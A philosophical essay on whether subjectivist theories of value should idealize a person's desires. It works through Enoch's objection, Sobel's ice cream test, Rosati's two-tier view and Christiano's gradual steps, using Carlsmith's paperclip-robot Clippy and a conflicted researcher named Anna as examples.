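Another reason to idealize is that theories that don't idealize seem to give the wrong verdicts. Carlsmith says that, for him, a key aim of idealizing subjectivism is to allow that people can question what they should value and get the answer wrong. Idealization lets what is valuable relative to a person differ from what she now cares about. If the two couldn't differ, it is hard to see how she could be mistaken about her ends.

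Enoch replies that extensional adequacy isn't enough, and that a theory needs some appeal besides its verdicts. We could in principle construct many theories that fit all our confident judgments. For example, chemists could keep adjusting a pill until everybody who takes it wants exactly what we think is good for them. The theory that a person's good is what she would want after taking the pill would then fit our judgments perfectly, but nobody should believe it.

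Sobel doubts that subjectivists have been rigging their theories in this way. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, and anyone trying to reach particular answers would choose a more predictable procedure. This is a good reply to a charge of deliberate rigging. It is less convincing if philosophers add conditions one at a time, such as calm for Ernesto and vivid imagination for Denny, whenever a case comes out wrong. They might not foresee everything the finished procedure implies, but they would have chosen each part to get a verdict they already wanted.

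None of this gives us a reason to idealize Clippy. Its actual goal and the facts about the machines already yield sensible verdicts about what it should do. A well-informed Clippy still wants paperclips, so more information won't remove the absurdity some people will see in paperclips being valuable relative to anything. There is a real demand for better verdicts about people, but much of it concerns means, and a subjectivist can already explain mistakes about means by appeal to actual desires.

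### What people do when they are unsure

A woman who is thinking of becoming a baker might try getting up at three in the morning for a week. Lewis suggested that ordinary habits like this support idealization. When we don't know whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine or experience it more fully, and we trust the desires that result. We also tend to trust desires most in matters of taste, where it is unusually easy to know what the options are like.

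Enoch accepts this description for the sake of argument but thinks it supports the realist. In his view, everyday thought about value is realist in a primitive way. People try to imagine their options vividly because they assume, perhaps without noticing, that this will help them see what is really worth having. The assumption may be false and still be the best explanation of what they do.

He draws an analogy with a community that settles questions about God's will by asking what an Ideal Prophet would say after long fasting and prayer, far from anyone who might bribe him. The believers have a good reason to insist on these conditions, because they think the conditions help the prophet hear God. An atheist can explain the practice by citing that belief without sharing it. But it would be strange for her to then claim that God has a will after all, and that it consists of whatever the ideal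 prophet would report. A subjectivist who rejects realism but keeps the idealization seems to make the same move.

Enoch makes an exception for theorists who say that our ordinary idea of value is confused and propose a replacement that keeps as much of our practice as possible without the realism. He concedes that they are better placed to defend idealization by pointing to that practice. Sobel observes that this is a large concession, since Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in roughly this spirit.

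But revisionists still have to decide what to keep. The atheist might keep consulting the fasting prophet because his advice is calm and nobody has paid for it, but she would need to explain why calm advice is useful when there is no God for him to hear. Likewise, a revisionist who gives up independent facts about value needs to say what informed desires are good for. Enoch's concession leaves room for an answer but doesn't supply one.

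Some of Enoch's critics look for a reason to idealize in an analogy with colour. Many philosophers think that being red is, roughly, looking red to us. They don't conclude that a tomato turns brown under an orange street lamp, because they count only how it looks to people with normal eyesight in decent light. So a property can depend on our responses even if some of those responses don't count.

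The colour analogy shows that a subjectivist can restrict which responses count, but it does less to justify any particular restriction. Daylight suits our purposes because in daylight we mostly agree about colours and can tell ripe tomatoes from green ones. When value is relative to a single person, there is less need for agreement, so the restriction would have to serve a purpose of her own. If she wants to make plans that she won't regret when she carries them out, that actual desire gives her a reason to consult her informed desires, which matter because they help her avoid regret. Clippy ranks outcomes the same way under all conditions, so it doesn't need a rule about which conditions count.

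The same critics' second reply is that everyday thought about value isn't realist. People who worry that they want the wrong things assume that they could be misrepresenting something, but it needn't be an independent order of values. This weakens Enoch's explanation of our habits, although a subjectivist who never idealizes can also explain many such mistakes. The man who reaches for the petrol misrepresents what is in the glass, and his actual desire for gin is enough to make this a mistake that matters.

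### Any idealization, or this one

Others had pressed subjectivists on this point before Enoch. Arthur Ripstein argued that there are many possible constraints on desires, and that we can't choose among them without looking at the results. He thought that preferring some results to others would require an independent standard of practical reason, which the idealization was supposed to make unnecessary. Hallvard Lillehammer allowed the idealizer two options. If the idealization is meant to produce answers that are correct independently of the procedure, the theory is no longer subjectivist. If it is there because informed desires are more rational, the idealizer has used the normative notion of rationality in a theory meant to explain normative facts in modest terms.

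These objections leave open whether a subjectivist should idealize at all. Ripstein's, for instance, concerns the choice between idealizations. Enoch goes further and concludes that non-revisionary subjectivists have no good reason to move away from actual desires. Someone could therefore answer Enoch by showing that desires based on some information have more authority than desires based on none, but still have no answer to Ripstein, because she couldn't choose between a week in the library and a week of vivid imagining.

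The choice of idealization procedure makes no practical difference for Clippy, because every procedure that leaves the slot unchanged produces the same ranking. A person's desires may change in different ways under different procedures, so the weaker objection is serious for her even if Enoch's fails.

Sobel discusses a defence of idealization close to the one that worried Lillehammer. Hume held that reason discovers what is true and false, and that desires can be neither, but reason can still influence desires by supplying the facts on which people base them. A person whose desires are informed by all the facts is then as rational as she can be, so deferring to her hardly seems ad hoc. Sobel sets this defence aside because it doesn't match what the best-known subjectivists proposed. Williams asked only that the agent avoid false beliefs, and Lewis only that she be able to imagine accurately,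 though both presumably agreed that knowing more truths makes a person more rational.

Desiring something in the light of the facts also differs from desiring it because the facts have had some effect on you. A long book about the war might bore Tomas until he stops caring about his grandfather's medal. Every belief he gained would be true, but it is hard to see why his boredom should be a more rational response to the medal than his fondness. Clippy's case shows another limit of this defence. Clippy can use reason to learn everything about wire and machines, but its goal doesn't change in response to facts, so the informed Clippy's goal is no more a product of reason than the original's.

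Williams's reason to idealize is that any rational deliberator already has a general interest in being factually informed. Sobel rejects this, but it has the merit of starting from the agent's actual attitudes. Because Clippy wants clips, it wants to know whether machine A works. If most human curiosity about our options is like this, Williams's reason supports correcting our mistakes about means, but does not obviously support replacing our ends. Some people would also rather not know certain facts, such as whether they carry the gene for an incurable disease.

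### The ice cream test

Sobel's own answer is that information and experience help make a desire genuinely a desire for the option in question. He gives the example of a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The organizers might clean the taster's palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure she is equally hungry each time. People can see the point of these rules without knowing her favourite beforehand, and the test's designers can run it blind.

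For instance, suppose she has just brushed her teeth and gives lemon 3 out of 10, but would give it 8 with a clean palate. The low score is a good response to lemon mixed with toothpaste, but it is weak evidence of how much she likes lemon. The organizers clean her palate so that she responds only to the lemon ice cream, and they can see the need for this without any view about whether lemon deserves a high score.

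The test does track a fact that exists beforehand, namely how each flavour would taste to her, but this isn't a fact about value. Sobel can therefore agree with Enoch that improving a response makes sense when there is an independent fact to get right, but deny that the fact has to be evaluative. Her liking, once it responds to the real flavour, can still be what makes lemon better for her than vanilla.

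He extends this from ice cream to a person's good in general. If wanting something makes it good for you, we need to distinguish really wanting it from only thinking you do. On Sobel's account, your desire is truly for X when accurate and complete information about what X would be like creates or sustains it. A desire that depends on a false picture is, in a sense, a desire for the thing in the picture. The woman who longs to marry her high school sweetheart imagines a happy marriage to a man who suits her, but marrying him would not be like that.

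This also gives Sobel an answer to Ripstein. We can ask whether a proposed condition helps the agent grasp what the option is like, without first checking what she would then want. Cleaning her palate passes this test, and hypnotizing her fails it. Sobel (2017), in *How to be a Subjectivist*, adds that an idealization must be procedural, meaning it can't assume that certain goods are worthier of desire than others. Being procedural isn't enough, because a view that counted only the desires people have on Tuesdays, or while wearing a hat, would be procedural too. Those conditions are arbitrary because they don't plausibly help to capture the agent's own evaluative point of view.

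### What makes a desire "truly for" something

Sobel admits that in an ordinary sense a person can want X while being badly misinformed about it. In this sense, the woman does want to marry this man. So when Sobel says that her desire isn't truly for the marriage, he is introducing a further sense of "for", and an opponent may ask why desires that are truly for their objects in that further sense should have authority. He answers that they form a natural class and have a virtue as desires, which doesn't depend on whether they match our intuitions about what benefits people. A subjectivist who favoured the desires that fit their objects worst would look ad hoc.

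That answer is respectable but not decisive. A person's strongest desires also form a natural class, as do her longest-lasting ones. Accuracy is clearly a virtue in a belief, because beliefs are meant to be true, but by Sobel's own account desires aren't attempts to describe the world. If accuracy improves a desire, it must do so by improving the description of the option that the desire relies on, and it is a further claim that the desire thereby gains authority. Many subjectivists will find this claim natural, since they want to know what the agent favours and she can hardly favour an option she has never had in mind, but the answer gives opponents who don't already find it natural little reason to accept it.

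Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. The dispute was continuing when Sobel reprinted his article in a book defending subjectivism. Enoch (2018) reviewed the book for *Ethics* in *David Sobel, From Valuing To Value*.

It is also unclear how much information Sobel's reason requires. Hubin's tripe lover would never eat tripe again if she vividly pictured where it came from. She already knows what eating tripe is like, so if the option is that experience, her desire is truly for it. But if the option is eating the stomach of a cow, her picture of it leaves something out. Sobel mostly writes about what an option would be like to live through, which suggests the first reading. On that reading, his reason supports requiring much less than full information. This may be an advantage, since several philosophers, including Sobel, have doubted that anyone could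 have full information about all the lives open to her.

The most important objection for Carlsmith's argument comes from actual-desire subjectivism. Before the test began, the ice cream taster presumably already wanted a flavour she would enjoy. If so, the test only shows her which flavour is a means to enjoyment, and her actual desire gives her a reason to choose it. Sobel credits this reading to an anonymous referee. He replies that Enoch can't use it, because Enoch demands a rationale from Hubin just as he does from idealizers. Sobel also grants that Hubin's approach makes actual desires much easier to accept as a standard, and that it may fit the cases as well as idealization does. His reply therefore works only against Enoch. Someone who agrees with Hubin can accept the ice cream test and conclude that the idealization in it reveals what the taster's actual desire already favoured.

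To tell the two views apart, we need somebody who wants a thing for its own sake and not for the enjoyment. Ivo, for example, wants to live alone in a lighthouse. He knows how many hours of darkness to expect in winter and how loud the wind is. He doesn't expect to enjoy it much, and is drawn to the life itself. But he has never been alone for more than a day, and if he could feel in advance what the fourth month would be like, he would stop wanting to go. Hubin could say that Ivo wants the life however it feels, in which case he is making no mistake. Sobel would say that Ivo is attracted to an idea of the life that leaves out how the fourth month would feel. If Ivo's desire has definite content on this point, we can settle the dispute by finding out what it is. If it doesn't, because he has never considered how the fourth month might feel, then Sobel's account gives a verdict that his actual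 desire doesn't.

Clippy has nothing comparable to learn about paperclips. However well it gets to know them, it will want them just as much, so its desire for them passes Sobel's test automatically. The test makes a difference only if an agent's attitudes respond to what things are like.

### Whether actual desires have a head start

So far the burden of proof has been on the idealizer, because Enoch assumes that a subjectivist should start with actual desires and needs a special reason to depart from them. He concedes that much depends on this assumption. If the considerations that lead people to subjectivism were neutral between actual and idealized responses, the better verdicts of idealizing theories would be reason enough to idealize.

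Enoch denies that they are neutral. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain her behaviour, and that behaviour is the actual person's, not her idealized counterpart's. Railton wanted a person's good to engage her, and it doesn't help if an ideal adviser is engaged but she isn't. Enoch thinks no subjectivist would have idealized if appealing to actual desires had led to acceptable verdicts.

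Sobel finds it odd to draw this lesson from two philosophers who idealized. Williams held that a reason must be *capable* of motivating someone who deliberates soundly. If he had required it to motivate her as she is, nobody could fail to be moved by a reason she had, and he wanted to allow for that failure. As for Railton, people don't feel alienated from a good merely because they haven't yet discovered that they would like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be strange for them to refuse to ask because they don't yet have the desires they would form on hearing the answer.

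Enoch's starting point seems to include every actual desire, even those a person disowns. An addict may feel that his craving is the most alien thing about him. If the aim is to avoid alienating people from their own good, counting all their actual desires is a poor way to achieve it.

This refutes the claim that all actual desires have authority by default, but it is less effective against a more selective view such as Hubin's, which gives no weight to cravings that conflict with the agent's values. And Sobel claims only that people are *typically* not alienated from the desires they would have if they knew more. A devout woman might be appalled to learn that with complete information she would lose interest in prayer. Her informed desires could be truly for their objects, in Sobel's sense, and she could still feel alienated from them.

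Clippy's actual desires do have a stronger initial claim than its idealized ones. It has no disowned cravings, and its goal engages it completely. If told that a different Clippy would prefer staples, it would not care. But a person is closer to some of her possible selves than to others. The self who has tried pineapple is very close, and most of us would trust her judgment about whether we would like it.

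### Idealizing to find out what someone values

Dorsey agrees with Sobel that subjectivism calls for idealization, and even says that subjectivism's core commitment requires it. But he thinks most subjectivists have idealized in the wrong way, usually by adding full information or full experience to correct what the agent wants.

Dorsey's own account of valuing suggests a reason to idealize. According to Kelley (2021), in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*, Dorsey holds that a person values a thing just in case, under the proper conditions, she would judge it good for her in its own right and not merely as a means. This hypothetical judgment is what makes the thing something she values. On this account, idealization is part of what it is to value a thing rather than a way of improving values she already has, so we haven't said what she values until we have specified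 the proper conditions.

This would answer Enoch differently from the ice cream test. If what a person values consists in what she would believe under certain conditions, then a subjectivist who ties her good to what she values has already idealized and needs no further reason to do so. The account of valuing then needs justifying instead, since we can ask why a belief she would have under those conditions, but lacks now, should count as something *she* values.

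Carlsmith stipulates that Clippy cares about making paperclips, but caring about clips isn't the same as believing that they are good for Clippy. If Clippy has no beliefs about its own good, and wouldn't form any under the proper conditions, then on Dorsey's account it values nothing, even though an engineer can plainly read its slot. That could be acceptable as a claim about Clippy's well-being, but it seems wrong about Clippy's reasons. It is hard to see why a robot that cares about clips should need an opinion about its own welfare before it has a reason to make some.

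Human beings do have such opinions, so the account suits them better. It still makes a person's good depend on her views about what is good for her, and some people reject this. Kelley's objections concern welfare nihilists, who don't believe that anything is good or bad for anyone. A nihilist could still have a wonderful holiday, but the theory implies that it did him no good unless the proper conditions would change his mind. Sobel has a more basic doubt. He thinks the more plausible reason chocolate is better for him than vanilla is that he *likes* it better, not that he believes it is better for him.

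Sobel and Dorsey both appeal to the spirit of subjectivism, as does Enoch when he says that idealization betrays it, but that spirit is surprisingly hard to state. Subjectivists say that a person's good must fit her, resonate with her, or not be alien to her. Some critics doubt that any statement of this idea can support subjectivism. If it means that her good depends on her attitudes, it only restates subjectivism. If it means that her good must suit her nature, many objectivists can agree, since they also think that what is good for a fish differs from what is good for a person. If it is only a metaphor about resonance, it is too vague to favour one theory over another.

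Sobel partly meets this worry by narrowing the claim. In *How to be a Subjectivist*, he grants that Railton's requirement begs the question against many reasonable views when it covers the whole of a person's good. He defends it only for matters of mere taste, such as the choice between flannel and cotton pyjamas, where we choose something because it pleases us. In these cases, he says, an option must resonate with a person to benefit her, at least if she is rational and aware. This claim is much harder to deny, and it makes fairly clear that resonance means liking or favouring the thing. But the qualification "at least if rational and aware" brings in idealization. The qualification is plausible for matters of taste because nobody can like or dislike a fabric she has never felt. It would need a separate argument for Anna's duty to her father, which isn't a matter of taste.

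### A readable agent that can acquire tastes

Carlsmith claimed that idealization adds little when an agent's values are coherent and directly readable. Sobel's account suggests a test case that Clippy doesn't provide. Suppose a robot eats ice cream, and its design includes a table of scores for how much it wants each flavour. Vanilla, which it has tried, has a score of 7. Pineapple has a score of 5, the default for any flavour it hasn't tried. When the robot tastes a new flavour, a routine replaces the default with a new score, which for pineapple would be 9.

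The robot's scores are coherent, and an engineer can read all of them. She can look up the 7 and the 5, and she can get the 9 by entering a chemical description of pineapple into the routine, without giving the robot anything to eat. But she can't read off as easily which number sets the standard.

If the robot wants, above all, to eat whatever its routine would score highest, then the 5 for pineapple is a poor estimate. Choosing vanilla would be a mistake like running the broken machine, and the robot's actual goal already explains why, so idealization adds nothing. But the robot may have no such general goal and simply want each flavour as much as the table indicates. Then it wants vanilla more than pineapple, and the 9 is the strength of a desire it doesn't have. Sobel's reason to count the 9 anyway is that the 5 was never a response to pineapple. Heathwood's theory could also count eating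 the pineapple as a benefit if the robot loved it, but that doesn't yet give the robot a reason to try it.

So idealization can add something even when an agent's values are readable and coherent. For it to add nothing, the agent's attitudes would also have to stay the same if the agent were better acquainted with their objects. Clippy meets this condition because Carlsmith stipulates that its goal is fixed. Sobel's argument therefore doesn't undermine Carlsmith's verdict about Clippy, but that verdict doesn't extend to every agent whose present desires we could read.

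Sobel's account also helps with the Clippy that would rewrite its own slot after studying chemistry. If it came to want staples because it now understood what they are like, its new goal would have some claim to authority. If studying chemistry merely set off a process that happened to end in "maximize staples", the change would be no more evidence about staples than Tomas's boredom is about the medal.

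People acquire many tastes the way this robot does, and have few general desires precise enough to settle every new case in advance. A complete scan of someone's present desires could therefore miss things that are valuable relative to her, unless it also covered how she would respond to what she hasn't tried. This gives idealization a real but limited use. Anna could spend a month in the research post and a month at home with her father, and form an accurate impression of both lives. She might still want both, and each desire would be for its object as it really is.

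## Choosing a procedure when a person's attitudes conflict

If Anna still wants both lives once she knows what they are like, better acquaintance with them won't help her. To determine which life is better relative to her, idealization has to resolve the conflict as well as inform her.

Carlsmith thinks the main purpose of idealization in the human case is to resolve conflicts among a person's attitudes. But a great many procedures would produce a consistent standard of some kind. For example, hitting a man on the head or rewiring his brain could make him want above all to eat bricks, or to have as much helium as possible.

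When the engineers upgraded Clippy, they could rule out changes like these by comparing the slot before and after. We can't apply the rule "Don't change the person's values" to Anna in the same way, because she has no stored ranking of her work and her father to compare with the result. According to Carlsmith, the values we want to protect are the ones that come out of the procedure, so we can't use them to choose the procedure.

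This is a little too strong, because Anna does have some settled desires. She cares about her father, and a procedure that left her indifferent to him would have changed a desire she plainly had. A subjectivist can forbid any procedure that simply destroys such desires, which excludes the bricks and the helium. But he can't protect everything Anna wants, because resolving a conflict requires at least one of the conflicting attitudes to give way.

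### Three cities

Francene can turn her circular preferences into a ranking in three ways, depending on which preference she drops:

| Preference she drops | Ranking that remains |
|---|---|
| Los Angeles over New York | New York, San Francisco, Los Angeles |
| New York over San Francisco | San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York |
| San Francisco over Los Angeles | Los Angeles, New York, San Francisco |

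Carlsmith supposes that she would settle on the first ranking after reflecting on the money she loses by trading tickets. But any of the three rankings would stop the loss, so reflecting on it gives her a reason to abandon her circular preferences without giving her a reason to choose the first ranking over the other two.

Knowing how strong the preferences are might help. Suppose she would pay $5 to swap a San Francisco ticket for a New York one, $3 to swap Los Angeles for San Francisco, and $1 to swap New York for Los Angeles. Making all three swaps would cost her $9 and leave her with the ticket she started with. If she drops the weakest preference, for Los Angeles over New York, she gets the ranking in Carlsmith's example. This seems the obvious choice, since she gives up a preference worth $1 to her and keeps the ones worth $3 and $5.

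But "drop the weakest" is a rule, and it isn't contained in the numbers. A different rule would give each city a score, by adding the strength of the preference for it and subtracting the strength of the preference against it:

- New York: 5 − 1 = 4
- San Francisco: 3 − 5 = −2
- Los Angeles: 1 − 3 = −2

New York still ranks first, but the other two cities now tie, even though Francene would pay $3 to go to San Francisco rather than Los Angeles. If the flights to New York sell out, going to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles is worth something to her under one rule but not the other.

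She could also reject both rules and keep the preference she trusts most. Perhaps she has lived in New York and Los Angeles and slightly prefers Los Angeles, but knows San Francisco only from films. If she keeps her preference for Los Angeles over New York and drops the weaker of her other two preferences, she ranks Los Angeles first and San Francisco last.

Each rule has some merit. But if Francene doesn't already accept a rule, whoever applies it to her has to explain why it should have any authority over her. Even someone with a good answer to Enoch's question about why subjectivists idealize at all would still have to explain this.

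### Insight and manipulation

Most idealizers also want the person to know everything relevant, which could change her far more than tidying up her preferences would. Carlsmith suspects that a fully informed being would be more like a god than a well-read human. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe shows him an ideal world in which light bounces between tiny, mirror-like machines, carrying out a computation that no human concept describes. Galaxy Joe tells him it is a bit like happiness and a bit like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. Carlsmith would be inclined to create a world of happy puppies instead, which galaxy Joe warns would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

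Carlsmith knows that he would agree with galaxy Joe, an enhanced version of himself, if he went through the same enhancement. But he can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has noticed something precious or has turned into an alien with a human past. If both sets of values could be read directly, he could compare them.

His more everyday example is a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists. A woman who thinks of herself as an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. The book contains no falsehoods or mistakes in logic. She now regards reading it as a kind of brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had opened her eyes. Anyone designing an idealization for her has to decide whether it includes reading the book.

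One test for manipulation is whether the method would have worked with any message. If an orator can convince an audience of anything, his success is a poor reason to trust what they now believe. But people come to love their home towns in a similar way, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. The novel passes this test because its effect on readers depends on what is in it.

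The test we applied to Tomas and his medal is more helpful. If the novel makes the woman realize that she has always helped people in order to be admired, she learns something about what she already wanted. If it only makes selfishness look glamorous, it causes her to want something new, and her actual desires give her no reason to defer to the result. But one book can do both. It might show her that she resents always giving way to others, and noticing the resentment might make it grow. Whether the book has then revealed her egoism or created it depends on how much that resentment should have counted in the first place, which is what we wanted the procedure to determine.

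Sobel's requirement that a desire respond to its object as it really is doesn't settle such cases either. Carlsmith describes machines that produce bliss, whose users come to regard their time inside as the highest good. The machines affect the brain's reward signals in the same way as travel, good food or romance, but more strongly. The users know exactly what the bliss is like, so their desire for it is as well informed as a desire can be. They may have discovered how good it is relative to them or become addicted.

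### Procedures that ignore the person's attitudes

Carlsmith considers three ways to justify the choice of procedure: without reference to the person's attitudes, by appeal to her actual attitudes, or by appeal to the attitudes she would have after idealization.

Full information is Carlsmith's best candidate for a procedure that needs no support from Anna's attitudes. It prevents mistakes about means, but Anna isn't making any. A better justification is that if there are no independent facts about value, then no further fact could help someone who knows everything else, and the rest is up to her. Carlsmith has some sympathy with this, but Anna needs help with the part that is left up to her. He points out that a follower of Hume should have expected this, because if knowing some of the facts doesn't settle what to want for its own sake, knowing all of them won't either.

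It is also unclear why everyone should be idealized in this way. Carlsmith imagines a man with little interest in the truth, who would happily alter his own mind to lock in comfortable falsehoods. Idealizing him by giving him full information overrides his attitudes. And if full information has authority over every creature, then someone deciding whether to put down her dog Fido should consult a being that was once Fido but now has a brain the size of a galaxy. Most people would find that absurd. One could reply that Anna, unlike Fido, can wonder what she would want if she knew more, and care about the answer. That seems right to me about Anna, but it makes the authority of full information depend on her attitudes.

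Many philosophers would add reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting one's general principles and one's judgments about particular cases until they fit together. We then have to decide how much weight to give a simple principle against a strong intuition. Carlsmith considers borrowing the standards that work in science. A physicist may prefer a simple curve through her data because simple curves have predicted new measurements well. But nobody can take new measurements of how much Anna's father matters relative to her work, so the success of simplicity in physics is no reason to favour it here.

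Another suggestion is a "moral parliament", in which delegates for a person's different concerns debate and vote. Its advocates, Carlsmith says, rarely explain in detail how it would work, and the details matter. Suppose that Anna could also take a part-time research job near her father, and that her 100 delegates rank the options like this:

| Delegates | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
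| 40 | Post abroad | Part-time job | Full-time care |
| 35 | Full-time care | Part-time job | Post abroad |
| 25 | Part-time job | Full-time care | Post abroad |

If the option with the most first choices wins, Anna goes abroad. If the delegates eliminate the part-time job, which has the fewest first choices, and vote again, full-time care beats going abroad by 60 to 40. If they compare the options in pairs, the part-time job wins, beating going abroad by 60 to 40 and full-time care by 65 to 35. The three procedures give different results from the same concerns, and somebody also had to decide how many delegates each concern would get.

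More generally, Carlsmith worries that choosing every detail of an idealization procedure involves a value judgment. Idealizers tend to favour calm over anger and empathy over detachment, and they want to remove biases. The facts don't require these choices, and it is hard to say what counts as a bias in someone's values when there is no independent truth about what they should value.

Sobel would resist this. He thinks a procedure can be the right one even if the person rejects it, because people can be wrong about how to discover what they really care about. For him, all that matters is whether the procedure is in fact good at identifying the person's genuine concerns. This is a reasonable answer when the concerns are there to be found. But Anna's love of her work and her sense of duty to her father are both genuine, and she still has both after getting accurate information.

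### Letting the person choose

If no fact about the world determines which procedure to use, the person's own preferences might. A subjectivist can say that Anna's calm judgments should count for more than her angry ones because she trusts herself more when she is calm. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" includes a similar idea, since it appeals to what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

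But Anna may be as divided about procedures as she is about her life. On some days she thinks she should list the advantages of each option, and on others she thinks lists are a way to avoid her feelings. Telling her to use the best method wouldn't help, because she is divided about which method is best. An idealizer may hope that she has an implicit plan for working out her values, which we only need to carry out. Carlsmith doubts that most people have one. Anna's decision might depend on the weather, what she ate for breakfast, or what she has been reading, and so might her answer if we asked which day's decision best represents her plan.

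We also need a reason to give wishes about procedures, or about one's own desires, priority over other desires. Most of us are glad to let Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism win, but that may be because we dislike sadism. A man whose father taught him to despise softness might pity injured animals and wish he didn't. If wishes about desires always took priority, his ideal self would feel no pity, yet it seems that his pity should take priority over his wish to be rid of it. A desire doesn't seem to gain any special authority from being about another desire.

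Harry Frankfurt offers a better account of why some of these wishes matter. Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, quotes his remark that when a person identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels at which she might question it. On this view, Harriet's wish to be rid of her sadism matters because she has taken a stand, and she needn't ask whether she wants to have that wish. If the man has never made his father's contempt his own, his wish lacks this authority. If he has, his wish prevails over his pity, and an idealizer who wants to avoid that result needs another ground for doing so. The account can't help Anna until she takes a stand, because she identifies with both of her concerns.

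Letting her actual preferences decide would also mean that she couldn't be wrong about procedures. Suppose she decides to trust her list of advantages, and the list favours moving abroad and never visiting her father. She might well conclude that something was wrong with the list. Carlsmith thinks people do reason like this, judging a procedure by whether it would make them give up something they cherish. People also criticize each other's procedures. If someone were content to settle all his opinions at sixteen and never reconsider them, we would want to tell him that he wouldn't choose this if he knew more.

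### Letting the improved person choose

That thought leads to the view that the right procedure is the one a person would choose after idealization. Taken literally, this view is circular, because we can't find out what the idealized person would choose until we know how to idealize her.

We could instead require that anyone who went through the procedure would endorse it. Carlsmith objects that this requirement is far too easy to meet. The woman who reads the egoist novel will probably recommend it. If we brainwashed her into loving paperclips, she would be glad we had, because one more person would now be trying to make them.

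Ben-Moshe discusses a similar problem for Adam Smith, who held that we should judge conduct by the reactions of a well-informed and impartial spectator. The philosopher Geoffrey Sayre-McCord asked who should approve of the spectator's own standard. If the spectator judges it himself, he must approve, because in Smith's theory we approve of a feeling when we find that we share it, and he shares all his own. If a different spectator judges it, we need to know why he is the right judge of standards but not of conduct.

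Carlsmith runs into the same difficulty when he tries to add safeguards. He might say that something is valuable relative to him if he would want it after ten copies of him had thought for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. But then he wonders why he shouldn't use a hundred copies, allow a billion years, or add people to check the checkers. In ordinary life we stop checking because we run out of time, but an imaginary procedure has no such limit. Wherever he stops, he could have described a more careful procedure that might have given a different result.

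Ben-Moshe thinks the checking can stop with the actual person, and the test is whether ordinary people could recognize the best version of themselves in the idealized observer. They could recognize it in Smith's spectator, who is only a better-informed and less selfish human being, and whose point of view most of us could reach with some effort. A standard far above that one would be unintelligible to us, or would mean nothing to us even if we understood it. This is a good reason not to defer to galaxy Joe. The test helps Anna less, partly because Ben-Moshe is explaining moral judgment, and an impartial spectator might have no preference between the lives she could choose. She could also recognize the best version of herself equally in a devoted daughter and in a devoted scientist.

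### Rosati's two tiers

Rosati's "two-tier internalism", from a 1996 article on the good for a person, combines actual and idealized attitudes more precisely. It sets two requirements that something must meet to be good for someone:

1. Under certain improved conditions, the person would want it for her actual self, when she imagines being about to take up her actual self's position.
2. Under ordinary good conditions, she cares about what she would want under those improved conditions.

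Ordinary good conditions are the ones most of us are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, severely depressed or in the grip of a violent emotion. The person only has to be someone who would care what her improved self would want, even if she doesn't know what that is.

This lets a person in an ordinary, sober state reject an idealization. If the altruist, thinking clearly, doesn't care what she would want after reading the novel, then her later egoism is no guide to her good, however strongly she would come to endorse it. Carlsmith can likewise ignore galaxy Joe unless, in his ordinary state, he cares what galaxy Joe would want for him. A brainwashed person's approval of her own brainwashing doesn't count, because the approval has to come from someone who hasn't yet been through the procedure.

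The appeal to ordinary good conditions still involves some idealization, and a sceptic could ask why sober judgments should have this authority. Rosati can reply that almost everyone already trusts their sober judgments over their drunken ones. A more serious difficulty is that the veto may exclude too much. The devout woman may not care at all what her fully informed self would want. Her indifference could be a sensible refusal to defer to someone so unlike her, or it could be a narrowness that information would correct. Opponents of the view think that what is best for a person can be too remote from her present outlook to move her.

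Anna's problem is different, since she may care about too many of her possible selves. She cares what she would want after a year of solitary thought, and also what she would want after a year of talking to her family. Both procedures could pass Rosati's test, because it sets only a necessary condition for an acceptable procedure, and more than one procedure can meet it.

### Small steps

In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Paul Christiano suggests approaching the ideal gradually, with "little baby steps each of which ratifies the next". Anna could start by catching up on sleep. Once rested, she would decide whom to ask for advice, and after hearing it she would decide what to do next. The person who approves each change hasn't been through it yet, so a procedure can't win approval just by making people like it. Carlsmith replied that this seemed a reasonable version of idealization to defer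 to, including about how to continue idealizing.

The steps could still lead somewhere that Anna would reject now. Suppose each new version of her shares 99% of the previous version's values. After 100 steps, about 37% of her original values would survive (0.99¹⁰⁰), and after 500 steps, less than 1% would, even though each version might have been right to trust the next. This calculation assumes that the changes never cancel out and that we could measure them, which we can't do without a slot. But it shows that the original Anna might not approve of the overall change even if every version approved of the next step.

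Christiano regards "what an idealized version of me would judge good" as a useful heuristic that doesn't really work as a definition. It helps most when people are too busy with emergencies to think and could trust a safer, calmer version of themselves to do better. Once a few steps have dealt with the most obvious problems, people still face hard questions about which idealization is best, and then about what is good.

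He also warns that even simple steps involve value judgments. In politics, the people who arrange the first stage of a reform can change who holds power in the later stages, and he thinks something similar can happen among one person's desires. If Anna starts with a quiet week without her phone, her father can't ring her, and nothing competes with her interest in research. She might then design the next step to favour that interest without noticing.

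### The case for coherence

Everyone in this debate seems to want the final standard to be consistent. Carlsmith asks why consistency should be able to eliminate a person's other values when it could be just one more thing she cares about. He thinks there is more to say in favour of consistency but doesn't elaborate.

The usual argument is that inconsistent preferences cost people money. Francene could have spent her lost $9 on something else she wants, so her other desires give her a reason to stop losing money. But she could do that by refusing the next swap, without changing her preferences. She would then hold a ticket to one city while preferring another, as people do when they don't bother to change a booking.

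I find another argument more convincing. We want a standard so that we can say which option is better relative to a person. If Anna's standard ranks each life above the other, we can't use it to do this, so some degree of consistency is part of what makes it a standard. This is why consistency isn't just one more desire to weigh against her love of her work. The argument also limits how much consistency she needs, because she doesn't have to rank two concerns if she will never have to choose between them.

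Consistency is also easy to achieve in bad ways. If we removed all of Anna's desires except her fondness for liquorice, her attitudes would never conflict again. And some attitudes are harder to give up than a preference between cities. In an article on personal ideals, Buss quotes Jay Wallace's observation that our most important projects seem to make claims on us, so that a friend simply has to give support in a difficult time. Anna feels this way about her duty to her father. She can't justify dropping it by saying that it conflicts with her work, because her work conflicts with it just as much.

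### Information and rules

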